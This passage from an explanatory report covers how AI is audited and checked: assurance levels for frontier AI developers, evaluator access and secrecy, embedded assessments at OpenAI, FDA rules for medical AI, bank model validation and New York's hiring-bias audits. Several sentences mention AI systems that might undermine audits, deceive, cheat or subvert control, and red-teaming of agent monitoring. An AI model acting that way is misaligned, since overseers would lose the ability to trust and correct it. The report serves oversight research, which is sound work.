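| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
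| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests, read what the company gives them and interview a few key people. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. They would probably miss a version released before its tests had finished, because they don't check whether daily practice matches the documents. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other professions would not call this an audit. They estimate, very roughly, that one costs $300,000 to $600,000.

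AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare release checklists with what staff tell them, and use statistical signatures to confirm that customers are getting the model the auditors examined. These checks would expose careless work, selective reporting of good results, and the Monday release if it was in the sample. An AAL-2 audit is estimated to cost $1 million or more.

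At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything, and they review major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the developer has to pay the auditors. Most attempts at concealment would fail, but a company might still deceive its auditors by compromising the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and destroy sample chips to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. They estimate that audits at either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

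For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels are preliminary, and nobody yet knows how consistently auditors would apply them. They want researchers to measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be very difficult at best and AAL-4 to be infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure of both dates.

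The hardest problem for auditors at these levels is making sure that nothing important is missing from the evidence they check. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or quickly switch off a safety feature, and leave very little trace.

One proposed remedy is compute accounting, or tracking what a company does with its computing power. Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of work in three months, and auditors can match 97 of those units to known projects. A hidden training run in that period can have used at most 3 units. This rules out a large secret model but not a small one, and the calculation fails if the company has chips the auditors don't know about. The accounting is also technically difficult, so at lower levels auditors will probably have to take a company's figures on trust.

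Another obstacle is that the information that would reassure outsiders is often what a company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could help by letting a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. For instance, the company could record a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of the model during an audit and later prove that it is still running the same one. But the proofs need too much computation to be practical for the largest models.

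Auditors may eventually have to guard against attempts by the AI, as well as the company, to undermine an audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI systems capable of very sophisticated plans to do this seemed to be at least a few months away. At the end of the year, that estimate gives little assurance that such systems don't yet exist.

### When findings expire

An audit's conclusions, like test results, can go out of date because the system changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Developers have updated models during evaluations, and some providers silently switch to a weaker model when their servers are busy.

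One proposal is that every audit conclusion should list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changes materially, the certificate should lose its status or drop to a lower level until an auditor has reviewed the change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the system's behaviour for changes.

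Outsiders can monitor a company's AI systems without gaining control of them. A data diode, which sends information in one direction only, could transmit confirmation from a data centre that the machines there are still running the audited model, while making it impossible to send commands back in. A simpler option is to station auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions.

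There is no agreed threshold yet for which changes should suspend a certificate. If every small adjustment did, a frequently updated model would hardly ever have one, but a company that decided for itself which changes were important could keep a certificate that no longer meant much. Outsiders can sometimes detect a change in a model's weights by comparing its answers over time, but researchers have done little work on whether this would reveal a change in the model's standing instructions.

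### Secrecy on both sides

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, misuse of an evaluator's stolen login and access that stays open after the work has ended. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, with support from Google. It distinguishes three levels of access:

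- With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings, or train it further.
- With white-box access, the evaluator can see everything, including the weights and the training data.

Each additional level of access allows a more rigorous assessment but increases the damage a leak could do. Hurel and colleagues found no accepted standard for which evaluations need which access. As a result, developers restrict access out of caution, and evaluators go without information they need.

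Auditors also keep test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers often refuse to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. Some tests are also dangerous to share, since questions and answers about biological weapons could help someone make one.

Most of the proposed arrangements come from other industries. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on laptops that the developer monitors. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. A developer can also divide sensitive material between several auditors, so that no auditor sees all of it. Auditors can protect the tests by planting distinctive strings of text among the questions and checking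 later whether a new model has learned them.

Secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of computer hardware, could protect both the auditor and the developer. The auditor's tests can run on the developer's model inside the enclave without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

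Even with better security, there is disagreement about how much auditors should see. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want access to be deep enough to convince outsiders, and think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses it without a good reason. The Forum's rule is sensible for a narrow technical question but works badly when the auditor is looking for something the company may have left out, because the company can't fairly decide what information that search requires.

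Marking companies down for secrecy can also make an audit less credible. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers on safety, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some staff at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. If an auditor assumes that undisclosed practices are bad and insiders know otherwise, the company can dismiss the whole report.

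Even a well-informed auditor cannot publish everything. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Buck notes that the conclusions then rest on facts that readers never see. Readers have to rely on the auditor's judgement as well as honesty, so the published report should at least state what the auditor could not examine.

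### How far current practice goes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did some of the earliest outside assessments of frontier models. It later said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally committed to using its findings to decide whether to release the models. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. For example, it could not train GPT-4 further and never had the version that OpenAI released.

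Assessments have since become more common, but they serve very different purposes, of which the Frontier Model Forum describes three. An assessor may confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. An assessor may also examine the model with different methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. Or an assessor may provide extra staff or specialist knowledge, such as a biologist's help in designing a test. This help can improve the developer's work, but it isn't an independent check on it. The Forum says its account does not cover wider AI auditing. It also says that a review of documents shows how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in use.

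METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, for example, went beyond testing. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at AAL-1, and it had the limits one would expect at that level. METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

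Auditors' access widened in 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had three weeks of deep access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff, and found several weaknesses in how the company monitors its own AI agents. This access went well beyond that in the assessments Brundage and colleagues had described in January, which relied on limited internal documents and at most one staff interview. The work took place in July and August, and METR published the findings in October.

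In November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The pilots' rules cover a secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to control them. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which METR did not have in its early pilots. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and cheating.

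Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Anthropic had pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. By duration alone, Transluce's six weeks would fit AAL-1 and Apollo's four months could fit AAL-2. But AAL-2 also requires evidence about how the company makes decisions, and both teams have a narrower task.

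## How is AI checked in American medicine?

Frontier AI developers have so far agreed on the terms of outside assessments directly with the assessors. Makers of medical devices have less freedom, because American law forbids them to sell most higher-risk devices until the FDA has authorised them. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency regulates only some of the AI used in health care. It also does most of its checking before a product goes on sale. Hospitals have to do much of the remaining checking, and a plan to help them by building shared laboratories collapsed in 2025.

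### Which software counts as a medical device

The FDA's authority depends on what the software is for. Billing and scheduling tools fall outside it. The agency also leaves alone many low-risk "general wellness" products, such as apps that encourage exercise, under guidance it updated in January 2026 (Jones Day, *A Relaxing 2026*, 2026).

Tools that advise doctors are harder to classify. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such a tool is not a device if it meets all four of the criteria that the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

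- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
- It works from medical information of the kind that doctors discuss with one another, such as symptoms, a single blood test result or a published guideline.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

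Small differences in design can move a product across the line, as these examples from the guidance show.

| The FDA leaves alone | The FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same software, if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Software that recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | The same software, if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
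| Software that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | The same software, if it finds or measures abnormalities in the image itself |
| Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Software that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements |

The FDA classes an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a medical device because a doctor with only minutes to act has no time to check the software's reasoning. It also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. Software that advises patients directly counts as a device too.

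Under the January guidance, the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against tools that give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now go on sale without FDA review.

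For these products, the doctor takes over much of the regulator's job. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how well it did in clinical studies. Nobody at the agency checks the description before the product goes on sale, so a doctor who reads it is reading the maker's unchecked claims, much like the hospital that read Epic's figures for its sepsis model.

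### Three routes to market

For software that does count as a device, the evidence required depends on the risk and on whether anything similar is already on sale.

Most AI devices reach the market through clearance (the 510(k) route). The maker must show that its product has the same intended use as an older device that is legally on sale, and that any technical differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. For software that reads scans, the evidence is typically a test on stored images for which experts have already agreed on the right answers. Sometimes doctors also read the images with and without the software's help. The maker rarely has to show that patients fare better. In July 2025, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list, of which 1,195, or 96%, had come through clearance.

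De Novo classification is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. Because there is no older device to compare it with, the maker has to show directly that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. In 2018 the FDA used this route to authorise IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, and it was right about nine times in ten. A De Novo decision also sets conditions for later devices of the same kind, whose makers can then use clearance. The FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through De Novo in 2024 and cleared Bayesian Health's continuous sepsis monitor two years later.

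Full approval, known as premarket approval, is for the devices with the highest risk, such as those that keep patients alive. Similarity to an older product is not enough. The maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which normally takes clinical trials. Very few AI devices have gone this way. (None of the three routes gives access to the European Union, which has its own certification.)

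Clearance saves repeated work when a new device closely resembles an older one. With AI the resemblance can be superficial, because two models that do the same job may have been trained on data from different patients and may fail on different patients. Finding such differences requires test data, since comparing intended use and technical design won't reveal them.

### Updating a device after authorisation

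A maker normally needs a new FDA decision before significantly changing a device. This discourages makers from retraining a model, even when that would improve it. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA authorise certain future changes along with the device. A plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will implement and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

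Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays with signs of a collapsed lung. The FDA has cleared it for adults, on images from three brands of scanner. The company's plan lets it retrain the model every three months and add a fourth brand. For every brand, each new version must find at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in a set of X-rays that the company kept out of training, and must wrongly flag no more than 8% of the X-rays without one. If it meets both limits, the company can release it, update the labelling and tell its customers. If it fails for any brand, the old version stays in use. The company cannot use the plan to extend the software to children or to pneumonia, because those would be new uses.

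The company runs these tests itself and can run them often. Suppose a version that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A good plan therefore limits how often the company may reuse the test images and requires it to keep a record of failed attempts that an inspector can read.

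### What the record of authorised devices shows

The FDA's list of AI medical devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The agency warns that the list is incomplete, because it finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that radiology accounted for 76% of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* covers a study that classified the devices by specialty and found little AI in many fields that treat large numbers of patients.

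Few of these devices have strong clinical evidence behind them. IntuitionLabs cites a study of 691 devices that found randomised trials, the kind of study that best shows whether a tool helps patients, cited for only 1.6%. Makers had recalled 5.8% of the devices, or about 40. This recall rate is hard to interpret because a recall may involve only a software correction, and newer devices have had less time to go wrong. The rate would also be low if hospitals seldom looked for errors.

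The Medical Futurist reports that as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. Most American hospitals already use such models, chiefly for note-taking. The FDA has asked for comments on how it should regulate generative devices. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes a possible approach in which the maker first tests the device's competence, partly on benchmarks, and then confirms the results in clinical use. Monitoring after sale would depend on the device's risk. The comment period ended on October 19, and the FDA has not yet adopted this approach.

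### Why hospitals have to test locally

Epic built its first sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Staff had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

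Another hospital could not simply adopt Michigan's figures. Sepsis occurred in nearly 7% of stays at Michigan. If it occurred in 2% of stays at another hospital, and the model were equally good there at telling sick patients from well ones, staff would have to check about 26 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, because a larger share of the alerts would be for patients without it. Later studies showed that the model's accuracy also varied between hospitals, so a hospital needs its own data to measure accuracy and to choose an alert threshold that its nurses can cope with.

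Epic's rebuilt sepsis tool has since done much better, after hospitals tuned it on their own patients' data. The FDA has also authorised some other sepsis tools. But each hospital still needs to check an authorised tool itself, because the FDA doesn't know how ill that hospital's patients are or how many alerts its staff already ignore.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Diagnosis by general-purpose models is harder to test, since the system has to decide what to ask as well as what to conclude. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic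 System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The paper appeared in *Science*.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the test works. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals only what is asked for. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, this model makes up a plausible result. The researchers added this feature because the answer "not available" had hinted that the test was irrelevant. Another model marks the final diagnosis as correct if it would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. Doctors who checked a sample of these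 marks mostly agreed with them.

In MAI-DxO, one model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, the second chooses tests, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In the 2025 version, the panel affected cost more than accuracy. OpenAI's o3 model alone scored 78.6% and ordered an estimated $7,850 of care per case. With the panel, it scored 81.9% and the cost fell to $4,735. Because the underlying model accounted for most of the accuracy, a hospital that bought such a system would need to know which model it uses and when that model changes.

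The scores are impressive, and the emergency cases partly address the complaint that the journal's cases are too unusual. But Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and five of them have a dangerous disease. A system that found all five but also flagged one in ten of the others would send about 100 people for needless scans, yet it would get full marks on a benchmark made up of only those five.

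Simulated patients are also more helpful than real ones, who may forget when the pain started or don't mention their drinking. In a real hospital, test results can arrive late and scanners may be unavailable. The cost estimates leave out the pain and risk of procedures such as biopsies. The benchmark ends at the diagnosis, so it doesn't measure whether a doctor would have believed the system or whether the patient would have recovered.

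The comparison with doctors also needs care, because Microsoft tested its own system against generalists working alone, who in real life might refer such cases to a specialist. Doctors in the 2025 study could not use search engines, because they might have found the published cases. Doctors scored 20% in that study and 36% in 2026, when they had references, which suggests how much the conditions matter. But the gap between 36% and 83% is too wide for reference books to explain.

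In another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model a series of tasks, including cases from real emergency department records. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Real records contain the gaps and clutter that published cases leave out, but doctors had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect them. Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently, though EconoTimes found no start date.

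### The assurance laboratories that never opened

Few hospitals could run a study like that, and many struggle to check even a simple risk score. In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed a network of assurance laboratories in the medical journal *JAMA*. The laboratories would test AI tools against common standards, so that each hospital would not have to start from nothing. They argued, according to *Becker's Hospital Review*, that independent testing would reduce bias and make developers accountable. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, later spoke of about 30 laboratories, spread across the country so that their data would reflect its population. Officials in the Biden administration promoted the idea, partly because the FDA lacked the staff to do the testing itself.

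Critics objected first to who would be in charge. Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic were prominent in CHAI, and opponents, including the venture capital firm a16z, feared that large companies would control which start-ups could reach the market. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* describes a hearing in May 2024 at which Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", in which an industry takes control of its own regulation. Developers also worried that they might have to show their intellectual property to the academic hospitals likely to house the laboratories, which could have AI projects of their own.

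Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes an October 2024 meeting where about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would benefit. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would open by the end of the year.

By Anderson's account, CHAI gave up the idea in early 2025 after talking to hospitals, which were more interested in monitoring the tools they already had than in tests before purchase. One of the country's richest hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI did not announce the change until June.

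In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, and Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, attacked CHAI in a newspaper article. They refused to make taxpayers fund laboratories that the government could not hold accountable. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition. CHAI had dropped the laboratories months before the attack, which is sometimes blamed for their failure. Earlier political opposition may have made hospitals and companies more cautious, but the lack of a paying customer looks like the bigger problem.

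One small part of the plan survived. The company BeeKeeperAI began testing heart failure models in a secure environment, on data from two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* notes that the service cannot validate a model for an individual hospital. Even a complete network would have had this limitation. A central laboratory could have shown that Epic's first sepsis model was weaker than advertised, so that hundreds of hospitals didn't have to find this out themselves, but each hospital would still have had to set its own threshold. The American Heart Association is developing a similar laboratory with the company Dandelion Health, only for models that predict heart disease and related conditions.

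### Accrediting the hospital

Several organisations now assess how a hospital manages its AI instead of testing every product. URAC, a health care accreditor, and the Consumer Technology Association, an industry body, announced programmes in late 2025. In *AI Certification Initiatives Surge as Trump Orders National Framework*, Gamble (2025) links the growth of these schemes to the end of CHAI's laboratories and the lack of federal rules.

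The Joint Commission could have the most influence, because it accredits most American hospitals, and its accreditation can serve as proof that a hospital meets Medicare's safety conditions. In September 2025, it and CHAI published guidance that hospitals should put someone in charge of AI, protect patients' data, check tools for bias, monitor them in use, train staff and report safety incidents confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals can ignore it without risking their Medicare income. CHAI has since given buyers more practical help, including a playbook, released in October, for deciding which AI tools to adopt (CHAI, 2026).

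These schemes meet the needs that hospitals described to CHAI, and reviewing one monitoring process costs an accreditor less than reviewing 300 products. But a hospital could have a committee, a policy and a register of its AI tools and still not know how many cases of sepsis its model missed last month. An accreditor could check for this by picking a few tools from the register and asking for their latest results on the hospital's own patients.

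## How do banks and employers check their AI?

Large American banks have had less freedom than hospitals, which largely decide for themselves how closely to check their AI tools. Since 2011, federal supervisors have expected these banks to list their models, have independent staff test the important ones, and show the records to government examiners. In New York City, employers that rely on certain automated hiring tools have had to hire an outside auditor every year since July 2023 and publish the results. Banks spent heavily on checking their models, but researchers who looked for the employers' audits found very few.

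### How a bank checks a model

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to detect money laundering and to estimate how much they would lose in a recession. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that such a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Fed's reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the looser *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which keeps the same basic procedure.

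Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which mortgage applicants will fail to repay. The bank adds it to an inventory of all its models, then decides how much scrutiny it needs based on how complex it is, how much money depends on it and what the bank uses it for. If a model matters little, the bank may just monitor it. This one helps decide billions of dollars of lending, so it gets a full validation, normally before anyone uses it.

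To validate a model, specialists who did not build it first ask whether its design rests on sensible assumptions and whether the data behind it reflect the bank's current customers. A model trained only on years of rising house prices, for example, may be useless in a slump. They also compare the model's predictions with what happened. If it predicted that 2% of a group would default and 4% did, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it. The bank repeats this comparison while the model is in use, because customers and markets change.

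The agencies define "effective challenge" as criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing "to effect any change". In practice, that standing has to include the power to keep a model out of use, or the head of mortgage lending could ignore the validator. The bank's internal audit department checks whether the validators did their work properly, generally without repeating it, and government examiners can review the records of both.

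Many models come from vendors who won't reveal their code or data. The agencies still want the bank to validate these models, through its own staff or an outside firm, and to monitor how well they work. A hospital that buys a sepsis model has much the same problem, but no federal examiner asks for its validation records.

### Auditors on the payroll

Bank validators amount to an internal auditing profession. Like the Boeing employees who helped certify the 737 MAX, they work for the company whose products they check. They have some protection against pressure from management, because a manager who overrules a validator may have to explain the decision to examiners from the bank's regulator.

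The 2011 guidance was never a law, but *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was in effect a rule. An examiner who found validation records missing could issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix the problem. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports that banks spent substantial amounts on validation and documentation, and that the guidance proved more prescriptive in practice than the agencies had intended.

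The agencies have never set a ratio of validators to models, so the cost of staffing depends mostly on how many models need a full validation. If a hypothetical bank has 500 models and each needs a yearly validation that takes one specialist six weeks, the bank has 3,000 weeks of work a year, enough for about 65 people working 46 weeks each. If only the 100 most important models get a full validation and the other 400 get two days each, the bank has 760 weeks of work, enough for about 17 people. The size of the department can therefore depend on which models an examiner considers minor. A small bank with five models has much less work, but it still needs someone who understands models and had no part in building or choosing them.

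### What changed in April 2026

The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an earlier notice that community banks do not have to validate their models every year.

The bigger change is that banks will no longer face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the guidance. Examiners can still act when poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. But an examiner who finds no validation records now has to show that their absence was unsafe or unlawful, which is much harder than showing that they are missing.

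The agencies also write that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is sensible, since a separate department can do poor work, but it makes independence harder to check because an examiner can assess an organisation chart more easily than a validator's motives.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

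### Generative AI and agents

The April guidance leaves out generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It applies to a statistical model that scores loan applications, but not to a language model that summarises the same applications for a loan officer, even if the officer relies on the summary just as heavily. The agencies tell banks to choose controls for generative AI and agents through their general risk management. They also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Such a request imposes no new rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

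The old procedure doesn't fit for several reasons. In February, before the revision, *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (Sharma, 2026) questioned whether the 2011 definition of a model could cover systems that are dynamic, probabilistic and increasingly autonomous. The current definition has a similar problem because it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one, but an agent that pays an invoice has made no prediction to check. The bank also usually rents the underlying general-purpose model, and the vendor may update it a week after the validators finish.

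PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that AI had become a subject of routine bank examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three top American regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Smaller banks can expect similar questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use.

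In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It deals mainly with the generative AI and agents that banks use today, and its title is a new name for AI that the agency took from an executive order. The OCC suggests that controls should depend on what could go wrong and how much power the bank has given the system, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. Under the April guidance, deterministic rule-based software generally isn't a model, so a bank that relied on its model inventory could overlook such an agent.

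Examiners may also ask how people supervise the system. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains the two main arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each output or action before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. A person can hardly approve every payment when a bank's agent makes 10,000 an hour, and watching the system works only if the person can notice a bad payment in time to stop it. The framework gives examiners a detailed list of questions about agents, but it sets no enforceable requirements, so a poor answer is not in itself grounds for action.

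### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes enforceable duties on employers that use software to score, rank or classify candidates for jobs or promotion, if they give the result enough weight. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company beyond the fee, post the audit on their website each year and tell candidates that they use the software.

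The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, calls for a closer look at possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.10, would comply with it, although the employer might still be breaking other discrimination laws.

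The audit must also cover combinations of sex and race, because separate ratios can hide a problem. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and the tool selects 18 of the Black women and 30 people from each other group. The ratio is 0.8 for women overall and for Black applicants overall, but 0.6 for Black women.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. If ten people from a group apply, choosing two instead of three cuts the group's selection rate from 30% to 20%. The city therefore lets employers leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

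An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. Software that chose candidates at random would score close to 1 for every large group. A bank's validators would reject such a model because they start by checking whether it predicts anything.

### The search for published audits

In late 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for audits from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

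An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, so these figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or never had to comply.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

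### Why so few employers published

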